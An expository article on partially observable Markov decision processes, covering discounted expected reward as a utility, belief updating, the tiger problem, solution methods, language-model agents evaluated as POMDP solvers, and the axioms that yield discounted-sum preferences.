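# Expected Discounted Reward as a Utility for Decisions Under Partial Observability

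## What is a partially observable decision process, and what does it maximise?

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it can only partly observe. At each step the agent picks an action, the world changes, partly by chance, and the agent receives a signal that gives some information about the world's current state. The agent also receives a numerical reward at each step. The usual aim is to maximise the expected sum of these rewards, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Researchers have applied the model to machine maintenance, auditing, robot navigation and patient care.

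The aim deserves as much attention as the rest of the model. Anyone who adopts it takes a position on what is worth having and when, which is easy to do without noticing because the aim comes with the model.

### The parts of the model

*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) motivates the model with the example of a doctor treating a patient. The patient's complaints are rarely enough for a diagnosis. The doctor can wait, order tests (which have their own costs), or go straight to a drastic treatment such as surgery. If she waits, the disease may progress beyond the point where a treatment would work. If she picks the wrong treatment, she may make the patient worse or rule out the right treatment later.

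A small version of the case, with invented numbers, shows every part. Suppose the illness has a mild and a serious form, and the doctor sees the patient once a week.

| Part | Meaning | In the doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| States (S) | Everything about the world that matters for what happens next | Mildly ill, seriously ill, recovering, well |
| Actions (A) | What the agent can do at a step | Wait, scan, operate |
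| Observations (Ω) | The signals the agent may receive | Fever or none; a shadow on the scan or none |
| Transition probabilities (T) | The chance of each next state, given the present state and the action | A mildly ill patient who waits a week becomes seriously ill with probability 0.2 |
| Observation probabilities (O) | The chance of each signal, given the action and the state that follows it | A scan shows a shadow with probability 0.9 in serious illness, 0.2 in mild |
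| Rewards (R) | The number credited to a step, given the state and the action | 3 for a week mildly ill, 1 seriously ill, 2 recovering, 6 well; −4 for a week with an operation |
| Discount factor (γ) | The number that multiplies reward for each step of delay | 0.9 per week |

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by the first six of these and introduce the discount factor with the objective. "Markov" means that the transitions and rewards depend only on the present state and action. If a previous operation affects the patient's prognosis for next week, the state has to include that operation.

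The process is *partially* observable because the doctor never sees the state. She sees a fever or a shadow, each of which can occur in more than one state. If she could see the state directly, the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). She may not see the reward either, since the quality of the patient's week depends on the hidden state.

The scan does not treat the illness and is useful only for the signal it produces, but the model represents it like any other action. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nearly every action both changes the world and yields information. For example, a robot that stops to ask the way arrives later, and one that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

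A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history, the sequence of actions and observations so far. Histories grow without limit, so instead of tracking the full history, the doctor can keep a belief, a probability distribution over the states, and revise it after each observation. If she gives mild illness a probability of 0.75 and serious illness 0.25, the expected reward of waiting this week is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5.

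### From a sequence of rewards to one number

The standard objective is to choose the policy that maximises

E[Σ γ^t r_t] = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …].

Here t counts the steps from zero, and r_t is the reward at step t. The factor γ^t discounts later rewards, so the present reward has weight 1, the next has weight γ, and the one after that has weight γ². The sum Σ of these weighted rewards is the discounted return of one particular course of events. E averages this return over all possible courses of events, each weighted by its probability. Chance affects the patient's initial condition, how the illness develops, and the scan results, which influence the doctor's later decisions. The probabilities also depend on the policy, although it does not appear in the formula.

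In one possible course of events, the doctor operates at once and the operation works. The patient has a bad week, then a week of recovery, then two weeks in good health.

| Week (t) | Reward (r_t) | Weight (γ^t) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.729 | 4.374 |

The products add up to a discounted return of 7.034. Working backwards gives the same figure with less arithmetic. The reward in the last week is 6. The discounted return from week 2 onward is therefore 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4; from week 1, it is 2 + 0.9 × 11.4 = 12.26; and from week 0, it is −4 + 0.9 × 12.26 = 7.034. Most methods for finding good policies use this step of adding the present reward to γ times the value of everything after it.

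Suppose instead that the doctor waits, and the patient has two weeks of mild illness followed by two of serious illness, for rewards of 3, 3, 1 and 1. The plain sum is 8, compared with 10 for the operation. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, waiting has a slightly higher discounted return, 7.239 compared with 7.034. With a discount factor of 0.95, the operation has the higher return again, at about 8.46 compared with 7.61. The medical facts are the same in each comparison, so the choice of γ determines which course is better by this measure.

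The horizon, the number of steps the sum covers, also matters. Four weeks is short for a decision about surgery. If a patient who recovers stays well permanently, each week of health adds a reward of 6, and the endless series of rewards is worth 6/(1 − γ) = 60 when it begins. The operation then has a discounted return of 46.4, while waiting has a return of 13.8 if the serious illness that follows is also permanent.

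Discounting is one of several ways to turn an endless sequence of rewards into a single number. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) compares it with the total reward and the average reward per step. The total can be infinite, in which case an endless run of ones has the same total as an endless run of hundreds. The average avoids that problem but ignores the rewards in any finite stretch, so a million now followed by ones for ever has the same average as nothing now followed by ones for ever. A discount factor below one keeps the total finite and still gives the present some weight. Kaelbling and colleagues use the discounted sum throughout, but they suspect that many problems modelled as POMDPs call for the average instead. They describe the discounted policy as a convenient approximation for a task that truly never ends.

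### Reward, utility and value

Reward, utility and value are easy to confuse. A reward is assigned to a single step, a utility to a whole course of events, and a value to a policy followed from a given state or belief.

An example from Poole and Mackworth shows that the action with the lower reward can have the higher value. Sam decides each weekend whether to party or relax, and knows whether he is healthy or sick. Partying always has the higher reward, 10 against 7 when he is healthy and 2 against 0 when he is sick. But a sick Sam has an even chance of being healthy the next weekend if he relaxes, and one chance in ten if he parties. With a discount factor of 0.8, and the best choices on every later weekend, relaxing while sick has a value of 23.81 and partying a value of 22.0, so relaxing is the better choice. When Sam is healthy, partying has the higher value, 35.71 against 35.10.

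Value is also an average, so it may not equal the return from any possible outcome. Suppose the doctor's operation works with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the patient seriously ill, with rewards of −4, 1, 1 and 1 and a discounted return of −1.561. The value of operating over the four weeks is then 0.7 × 7.034 + 0.3 × (−1.561), or about 4.46, although each patient's actual return is either 7.034 or −1.561.

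Utility comes from decision theory, where its definition doesn't involve steps or discounting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the basic rule of expected utility theory as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each whole outcome, so that ranking gambles by their average number gives the decision-maker's own ranking. The number need not be a sum over weeks. One patient might judge an illness by its worst week, and so prefer waiting (worst week 1) to the operation (worst week −4). Another might care only about the final state, and choose the operation. Both patients have utility functions over courses of events, but neither function is a discounted sum of the weekly rewards in the table.

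Poole and Mackworth describe rewards as a way to factor utility through time. If we treat maximising E[Σ γ^t r_t] as maximising expected utility, we assume that the utility of a course of events is its discounted return.

The shape of a utility function matters as much as its inputs. Suppose the utility of x coins is √x, and someone offers a choice between 36 coins for certain and a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing. The toss pays 50 coins on average, but its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The certain 36 coins have a utility of 6, so they are the better choice. Any certain amount above 25 coins is better than the toss, because the first 25 coins add 5 to utility and the next 25 add only about 2.07. A function whose graph flattens in this way is concave. Economists call this diminishing marginal returns, meaning that each further unit of the good adds less utility than the one before.

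The idea goes back to the eighteenth century. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), Bernoulli observed that a poor man generally gets more utility than a rich man from an equal gain. He allowed for very rare exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has two thousand ducats and needs two thousand more to buy his freedom.

A POMDP can accommodate some concavity without any change to the objective. If the reward for a week is the square root of the coins spent in it, then spending within a week has diminishing returns. But the objective sums the discounted weekly rewards without applying diminishing returns to the total, so a tenth good week adds its full discounted reward, however good the other nine were.

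### Where the model came from

The theory grew out of practical problems of planning in stages. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) described a general class of these problems, in which a decision-maker acts repeatedly on a system described at any time by a set of state variables. At the RAND Corporation, he gave the Markov version in *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957). His example was a machine that sometimes produces defective items and sometimes breaks down. At each stage the operator may produce another item, inspect a likely source of trouble, or replace parts. The operator knows the state, which is the number of items produced since each source was last inspected, and aims to keep the expected cost of production low.

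Bellman's equation for this process works backward like the calculation above but has no γ, so the model can be used without discounting. Bellman added up costs or gains over N stages at full weight and proved that, when every state can lead to every other, the best attainable total grows in proportion to N. He therefore focused on the average per stage.

Researchers began studying decision processes with hidden states in the 1960s. In *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (1982), Monahan credits Shiryaev and Dynkin with the first studies of control under incomplete information about the state, and Drake with the first explicit POMDP. Åström, in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), and Aoki, at about the same time, formulated the problem for a finite number of steps as one of stochastic control, the branch of engineering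 that deals with controlling systems subject to chance. Monahan explains the difference between an MDP and a POMDP with a frog that jumps between lily pads. In an MDP the frog knows which pad it is on, but in a POMDP fog covers the pond, so the frog may not know.

The formulation became more useful in the 1970s, when operations researchers found ways to compute with it. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) gave an algorithm for finding the best policy when a fixed number of decisions remain, again using machine maintenance as the example. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (Sondik, 1978) dealt with discounted costs.

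Artificial intelligence researchers took up the model in the 1990s. They had handled incomplete knowledge mainly with logic, in planners that assumed the effects of actions were certain. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994) argued that this assumption often fails in low-level control, and brought in the POMDP and its discounted objective from operations research. The problems were small at first. The largest they reported had 23 states, 4 actions and 11 observations, and took just under half an hour to solve.

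### What the formula takes for granted

Using E[Σ γ^t r_t] as a utility assumes that value adds up over steps. Raising the reward in week 3 by one unit adds γ³ to the discounted return, whatever happens in the other weeks. A comfortable week is therefore worth the same after a month of pain as after a month of comfort, unless the modeller includes the earlier weeks in the state and makes the reward depend on them.

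The formula also discounts delayed rewards at a constant rate. With γ at 0.9 per week, delaying a reward by one week reduces its present value by a tenth, whether it was due tomorrow or next year. These reductions compound, so a reward thirty weeks away keeps about 4% of its weight.

Finally, chance affects a treatment's value only through the average discounted return. A treatment with a guaranteed discounted return of 4 ties with one that yields 20 or −12 with equal probability. A doctor who maximises the expected discounted return has no reason to prefer the guaranteed treatment, but a patient for whom each further unit of return adds less value than the last would choose it. Expected utility theory allows either preference, since it doesn't specify which utility function to use. Some philosophers think such caution may be rational even when the curvature of the utility function doesn't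 explain it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) counts risk aversion among four major challenges to the theory.

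## How does an agent choose when it cannot see the state?

The doctor has to choose a treatment based on her belief about how ill her patient is. She needs one rule for revising that belief as signals come in and another for using it to choose an action.

### Revising the belief

Suppose she starts, as before, with 0.75 for mild illness and 0.25 for serious, and orders a scan. During the week, a fifth of mild cases become serious (assume that serious cases stay serious). Before she looks at the scan, her belief should therefore be 0.6 for mild and 0.4 for serious.

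The scan then shows a shadow, which happens with probability 0.9 in serious illness and 0.2 in mild. She multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of a shadow in that state, and gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for serious and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for mild. The two add up to 0.48, the overall chance of a shadow. She divides each by 0.48 so that the new probabilities sum to 1, which gives serious illness a probability of 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. A clear scan would have lowered it to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08.

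The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. With an old belief b, an action a and an observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a) × Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b).

The first factor is the observation probability O(s′, a, o). The second is the sum of T(s, a, s′) b(s) over every state s the patient may have been in. The denominator is the same for every s′, so it only rescales the result.

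Failing to see something also counts as evidence. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in a row of four squares. It can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look alike, and it starts with a probability of one third for each of them. Each time it tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If it doesn't see the goal after one move, its probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move without seeing the goal, they become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, although every square it has seen looked the same.

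### Why the belief can replace the history

The future reward from any fixed plan for the rest of the process depends on the present state and on chance events still to come. By the Markov property, the probabilities of those events do not depend on the earlier history once the state is given. The plan's expected value after a history h is therefore Σ Pr(s | h) V(s), where V(s) is its expected value from state s. Two histories that lead to the same belief give every plan the same value, so the same plan is best after both.

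This argument also depends on the objective being a discounted sum. Past rewards add a fixed amount to the return whatever the agent does next, and all future rewards share a common factor of γ^t, so neither affects which plan is best. If utility were a concave function of the total, the value of the next unit of reward would depend on the reward already received, and the belief would have to cover past reward too.

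An agent needs to remember more than its single best guess about the state. A doctor who puts the probability of serious illness at 0.51 and one who puts it at 0.99 have the same best guess, but only the first has much reason to order a scan. Hauskrecht notes that even a belief over the present state is not enough if observations or actions are delayed. With a fixed horizon, the agent must also know how many steps remain.

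### Choosing from a belief

Since the agent always knows its own belief, it can treat the belief as a state that it sees. The problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are probability distributions, with the Bellman equation

V*(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | b, a) V*(b′) ].

The first sum, over states, is the action's expected immediate reward. The second sum, over observations, is the expected value of the agent's next belief b′, which depends on what it observes. An action can therefore be worth taking because it earns reward, leads to a better state, or leaves the agent better informed.

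Kaelbling and colleagues argue that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probability of each state, so the first sum is the true expected reward, not a reward for merely believing that things are going well. This argument does not hold if the model is wrong.

### The tiger problem

In the standard small example, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door and the problem starts again.

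Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100. The agent starts with b = 0.5. One sound from the left raises b to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.970.

| Lead of left sounds over right | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward of opening the right-hand door |
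|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

A sound from the left and one from the right cancel out, so left-right-left-left gives the same belief as left-left. In the discounted version that Kaelbling and colleagues solved, an agent that starts at even odds should listen until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, then open the door on the opposite side. If listening is accurate only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five.

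The agent pays for listening now and benefits later, so the value of listening depends on γ. The effect is easiest to calculate if we change the game a little. Suppose that it ends when a door opens, and that the agent may walk away at any time with nothing. Consider the plan of listening until one side leads by two. Two sounds agree with probability 0.745, and otherwise the agent is back where it started. The value W of the plan at even odds therefore satisfies

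W = −1 − γ + γ²(0.745 × 6.678 + 0.255W).

The table gives W for four discount factors. Its last column is for an agent that already has a lead of two and listens once more. The agent opens the door if the new sound agrees and otherwise goes back to waiting for a lead of two. Opening at once is worth 6.68 in every row.

| Discount factor | Value of the plan at the start (W) | Value of listening once more at a lead of two |
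|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.99 | 7.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.68 | 6.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 4.77 |
| 0.5 | −0.27 | 3.02 |

Without discounting, the agent should wait for a lead of three, and will meet the tiger about once in 183 games. At γ = 0.9, it should act on a lead of two, and will meet the tiger about once in 33. When γ is below roughly 0.56, it should leave without listening. Lowering γ therefore makes the agent investigate less and act on weaker evidence, even if the modeller only wanted to give the distant future less weight.

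### Why free information never hurts

A conditional plan fixes a first action, then a next action for each signal that may follow, and so on to the horizon. Such a plan has a definite expected value in each state. Under uncertainty, its value is the average of those numbers weighted by the belief, so with two states its graph is a straight line. With two steps left in the original tiger problem and no discounting, these plans are the best ones for an agent that leans towards the tiger being on the left:

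| Plan | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if it is on the right | Best when b is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen, then open the right-hand door whatever the sound | 9 | −101 | above 0.98 |
| Listen, then open the right-hand door after a left sound, or listen again after a right one | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |

Mirror images of the first two plans cover beliefs below 0.39. The agent uses the best plan at each belief, so the optimal value function is the upper envelope of the five lines. This function is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it is made of straight pieces and bends only upwards. Sondik proved that this holds for every finite horizon. Over an infinite horizon with discounting, the function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces.

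Because the value function is convex, the agent expects to do at least as well with a free signal as without it. The agent doesn't know which belief the signal will leave it with, but the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to its present belief. For a convex function, the average of the values at several points is at least the value at the average point. The agent could always ignore the signal and keep its old plan, which would leave the expected value unchanged.

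Free information can be worth nothing because it may not change the best action. With one step left and even odds on where the tiger is, the best action is to listen, which has an expected reward of −1. One free sound would move the belief to 0.85, but listening would still be best because opening a door would have an expected reward of −6.5. Two free sounds would be worth 5.72, because they often agree, and opening a door is then the best action. Knowing exactly where the tiger is would be worth 11.

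The guarantee depends on expected value, which makes each plan's line straight. Several alternatives to expected utility theory drop this property, and an agent that follows one of them can have reason to refuse free information. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's probabilities are right and that what the agent knows doesn't change how others behave. A patient who hides symptoms from a doctor known to order scans would break the last assumption.

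### Why exact solutions are hard

The number of conditional plans grows too fast for an agent to find the envelope by listing every plan, computing its line, and keeping the highest line at each belief. In the tiger problem, a plan for t steps names one of three actions at each of 2^t − 1 points, because two sounds can follow each action. That makes 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and 14,348,907 for four. The growth is doubly exponential because the number of plans is exponential in the number of points, which is itself exponential in the horizon.

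Only five of the 27 two-step plans are useful, meaning that they are best at some belief. Exact algorithms save a great deal of work by discarding the others early, but Hauskrecht points out that finding all the useful plans is intractable in the worst case. Kaelbling and colleagues' algorithm, which avoids building the full list, became impractical at around 15 states and 15 observations.

Solving finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for these problems and generally expect them to be harder than NP-complete problems such as ordinary scheduling puzzles. For an infinite horizon, exact solution is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case (*Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and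 Halder, 2026). Discounting makes approximation possible, because rewards far enough ahead hardly affect the total.

### Approximate methods

Most practical methods don't try to find the best plan for every possible belief. Point-based methods choose a limited set of beliefs, usually by simulating the process and recording the beliefs that come up. For each one, the algorithm tries every action, works out the belief that would follow each observation, and looks up the best plan found so far for that belief. It combines each action with its follow-up plans into a new plan and keeps only the best new plan for each chosen belief, so there are never more lines than chosen beliefs. Each line still covers the whole range, so the result also gives a plan for beliefs between the chosen ones. In the tiger problem, the five beliefs 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97 are enough for an agent that starts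 at even odds.

Tree search plans before each action rather than in advance. It draws a possible state at random from the current belief and plays the process forward in a simulator, choosing actions and drawing observations. It repeats this thousands of times and stores the average discounted return for each action after each simulated history. As the averages build up, it spends more simulations on promising actions but still occasionally tries the others. It then takes the best first action in the real world. It can represent the new belief by a collection of simulated states that fit the real observation, instead of a full table of probabilities. Tree search is appealing because, as Zheng (2023) explains in *Generalized Object Search*, the full tree of beliefs is too large to evaluate, but part of it may be enough for a good choice. Zheng modelled a robot's search for objects as a POMDP,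 and a four-legged Spot robot running his system found a toy cat under a couch in less than a minute.

A shortcut called QMDP simplifies the calculation by assuming that the agent will see the state from the next step on. Under this assumption, the agent has no reason to gather information. If waiting and listening both give a reward of −1, QMDP ranks them equally.

All these methods need a model of the process, or at least a simulator, but a recurrent neural network can do without one. At each step it combines its previous memory, a list of numbers, with the latest action and observation to produce a new memory, which it uses to pick an action. This has the same form as the belief update, except that training sets the rule by adjusting the network's weights to increase the reward it earns or to improve its predictions of what it will observe. The memory tends to keep whatever information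 helped in training, which may be less than a full belief contains and need not take the form of probabilities.

Recent work combines the approaches. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes learning the transition, observation and reward models from recorded experience. An agent can then use these models with standard belief updates and planners. *LAMB* (2026) gives a language-model agent a learned numerical memory, with one part for shared evidence and separate weighted parts for competing hypotheses. Training uses the simulator's true states as labels, but the trained agent relies only on its actions and the feedback it receives.

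### Language models as agents

A language-model agent reads observations as text and writes its next action. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) treats this as a POMDP for two tasks, navigating a partly visible space and using websites. Such an agent usually rereads its history, the transcript of what it has done and seen, rather than keeping an explicit belief about the state.

In principle the transcript contains everything the belief does. Chattopadhayay and Halder object that a language model responds to the wording as well as the evidence, so two transcripts that support the same belief can lead it to different actions. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 40 tiger games that began with one free sound and ended when a door opened. One version of the agent saw only the latest sound, and another kept notes on its belief in ordinary language. Both opened a door right after the free sound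 in every game, won 32 of the 40 and had a mean discounted return of −12. A third version received the exact probabilities from a separate program. It listened 1.45 more times on average, won 38 games and had a mean return of 3.06. Always listening until one side led by two sounds would average about 4.5 from the same starting point.

The evidence is weak, however. The uncertainty ranges for the three means overlap, and in a separate run of 25 games the third version won only 84% and averaged −9.23. The design also called for telling the model to maximise its immediate expected reward, a rule that already favours listening at a belief of 0.85. The test therefore shows more about whether the model can use a probability it is given than about whether it can plan. On a larger task with 64 states, the returns did not show which version was better.

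*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on text games that involved finding objects in rooms and containers. The agent could query a separate program that gave each possible location of an object equal probability, then ruled out the places the agent had searched and rescaled the rest. Agents with access to this belief and a check on whether an action was allowed did better than the plain agent in every comparison. In one game, Sonnet had to heat an egg and put it in the bin, but the egg was already there. The agent without the belief searched until it ran out of actions, while the agent with it tried the more likely places first and then looked in the bin.

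Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the program helped only by remembering what the agent had seen. For the two smaller models, a version that stored past observations but gave no probabilities for unseen objects did consistently worse than the full belief. When some places were much more likely than others, the numerical probabilities helped agents finish sooner, though a list of possible places without probabilities led to similar success in the end. Sonnet gained little in the two games it could already finish almost every time, and much more in the harder third game. The researchers hand-wrote all the beliefs for these games, so the results don't show that an agent could learn beliefs this good.

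*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to maintain the belief themselves. One model keeps a list of claims about the world, each with a label from "confirmed" to "unknown", and a second chooses actions using the list and the latest observation instead of the full history. With a base model of about 3 billion parameters, the pair succeeded in 72.8% of text games, compared with 58.3% for a model trained to choose actions directly. With a 4-billion-parameter model the gap was smaller, 79.3% compared with 74.0%, and the direct model did better in the cooking game. The labels became more accurate during a game, with their mean squared error falling from 0.40 to 0.28. The action model's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the experiment tests whether keeping a belief helps but gives hardly any evidence about whether a discounted sum is the right objective.

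Errors in a belief can also compound. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, compare a model's belief with the one that Bayes' rule would give. They assume that the model's updating errors grow as its belief moves away from the truth, and prove that past some point it makes no further progress on average. This also harms training, because the useless steps at the end of a failed attempt count against the good questions at the start. They therefore cut an attempt short during training when progress stalls, for example when the model guesses a number that earlier answers have ruled out. On that guessing task, accuracy for one training method rose from 61% to 91%. On a film recommendation task, accuracy for another method rose from 15% to 56%, though OpenAI's o3-mini scored 83% without this training.

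An agent benefits from a good belief only if it acts on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of a 20-billion-parameter model to estimate its beliefs in a maze, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They split the value lost at each step into two parts. The first is the loss from not choosing the best action for the estimated belief. The second is what the agent would gain from knowing the state for certain, which cannot be negative because of convexity. When the model reasoned before acting, the first part fell from 0.467 to 0.268 and the second rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Its actions fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less certain. The maze was fully visible, however, so the uncertainty came from the model or from the method of reading its beliefs.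 That method located the agent correctly 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards, so part of the apparent rise in uncertainty may be measurement error. In three failures the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

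## Which preferences can be written as a discounted sum of rewards?

A discounted sum needs only a reward for each kind of step and a value for γ, but preferences over whole courses of events can be much more complicated. The patient who judges an illness by its worst week has definite preferences, but no reward that depends only on the current week can reproduce them. Economists and computer scientists have worked out which preferences can be written as a discounted sum. They start with weak conditions on rational choice and add stronger ones until only a discounted sum satisfies them.

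### What expected utility theory gives

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for preferences over gambles. In the table, A, B and C may each be a guaranteed outcome or a gamble.

| Axiom | Requirement | A patient who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent | Cannot compare a longer life with a more comfortable one, and is not indifferent either |
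| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Prefers waiting to a scan, a scan to surgery, and surgery to waiting |
| Independence | A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance p of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance of B, and otherwise C | Prefers surgery to waiting, but switches if there is an even chance that neither will happen |
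| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Accepts no risk of death, however small, for any gain in comfort |

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks gambles by their expected utility. The proof builds this function from the patient's choices. It assigns a utility of 1 to the best course of events and 0 to the worst. If she is indifferent between waiting and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best and a 0.3 chance of the worst, waiting has a utility of 0.7. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, so we may add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by the same positive number. Any other change would alter how the function ranks some gambles. The later proofs rely heavily on the utility function being unique up to these two changes.

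The outcomes are whole histories, and each has its own utility. In the tiger problem, three actions and two sounds make six combinations at each step, so there are about 60 million ten-step histories. The four axioms allow any assignment of utilities to these histories.

Such a utility is still a sum of rewards in a trivial sense. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that the reward for a step can be the change in utility that the step brings. If the worst-week patient has weeks of 3, 3, 1 and 1, her worst week so far is 3, then 3, then 1, then 1. The rewards are therefore 3, 0, −2 and 0, which add up to 1. The reward of −2 in the third week depends on the earlier weeks, and in general whoever supplies such a reward has to remember the whole history. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, so it doesn't require this memory, but it needs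 further axioms.

### Constant discounting when outcomes are certain

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences over endless programmes of consumption, with no chance involved. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate his argument with two main conditions:

- *Initial-tradeoff independence:* whether someone would exchange consumption today for consumption tomorrow does not depend on what comes after tomorrow.
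- *Stationarity:* if two programmes begin with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving everything else forward does not change which programme is better.

*The Koopmans Axiomatization*, on the history-of-economics site HET Website, gives an example of stationarity. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

These two conditions, together with some technical ones, make the utility of a programme a sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …, with a separate function for each period. Putting the same first item in front of every programme delays the rest by one period and, by stationarity, leaves the ranking unchanged. So V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + … ranks programmes the same way as V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + …. Two such sums can agree on every ranking only if one is a rescaled copy of the other, so each period's function is the previous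 one times a fixed factor γ, apart from constants that do not affect the ranking. The utility of the programme becomes u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …, where u is V₁.

Koopmans derived impatience rather than assuming it, at least for broad classes of programmes. Bleichrodt and colleagues obtain a γ below 1 from the condition that consumption far enough in the future cannot overturn a strict preference. If γ were 1 or more, the remote future would never lose weight. They also repair two faults in Koopmans's original treatment, which did not specify which programmes the preferences cover and accidentally ruled out unbounded utility.

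Koopmans left out chance, so his result does not settle how to rank gambles. Suppose all rewards are positive, and one patient maximises her expected discounted return while another maximises the expected square root of hers. A larger return has a larger square root, so the two patients rank courses of events that involve no chance in the same order, and both satisfy Koopmans's axioms. But the second patient is more cautious about gambles, because each extra unit of return adds less to her utility than the one before.

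Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, extended the argument to gambles. He kept stationarity and assumed that preferences over gambles about the future do not depend on present consumption. These conditions, with continuity, give

U(c₀, c₁, c₂, …) = v(c₀) + B(c₀) × U(c₁, c₂, …),

where the factor B lies between 0 and 1 but may vary with the amount consumed. To make B constant, Epstein had to add a condition in the other direction, that preferences over gambles about the first two periods do not depend on later consumption.

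The extra condition rules out some kinds of risk aversion. Suppose one coin toss decides between two good weeks and two bad weeks, while a second decides only whether a good week comes before or after a bad one. If a good week has reward 6, a bad week has reward 1, and γ is 0.9, both tosses have an expected discounted return of 6.65. Their expected returns are equal for any choice of rewards and γ, because each week is good with probability one half under either toss. No discounted sum of weekly rewards can therefore represent the preferences of someone who prefers the second toss because it avoids the risk of two bad weeks. Epstein's more general formula can represent them if B falls as consumption rises.

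Epstein took the probabilities as given. In *Time discounting under uncertainty*, Bastianello and Faro (2019) derive the probabilities from the person's preferences. They also obtain discounted expected utility, but assume a stronger version of stationarity.

### When preferences ignore the past

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) applies similar reasoning to decision processes, where an outcome is a finite sequence of states and actions. The paper adds an axiom called memorylessness to the original four. This axiom requires that if two gambles start from the same state, the agent's preference between them does not depend on how it reached that state.

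The worst-week patient violates this axiom. At the start she prefers a week worth 6 to a week worth 3. After a week worth 1 she is indifferent between them, because her worst week will be worth 1 either way.

The proof uses the uniqueness of utility. Take a single transition t, in which an action moves the process from one state to the next. Let L be any gamble that starts where t ends, and let t·L be t followed by L. By memorylessness, u(t·L) ranks the possible gambles L in the same order as u(L) does. Two expected-utility functions with the same ranking can differ only by a constant and a positive scale, so

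u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t) × u(L).

If the empty sequence has utility 0, r(t) is the utility of the transition alone, and the multiplier m(t) scales the utility of everything after it. Over several steps, the utility is r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃ + …, which is the usual discounted sum if every multiplier equals γ. An exponential utility of the total gain also has this form, with each multiplier shrinking as the gain from its transition grows.

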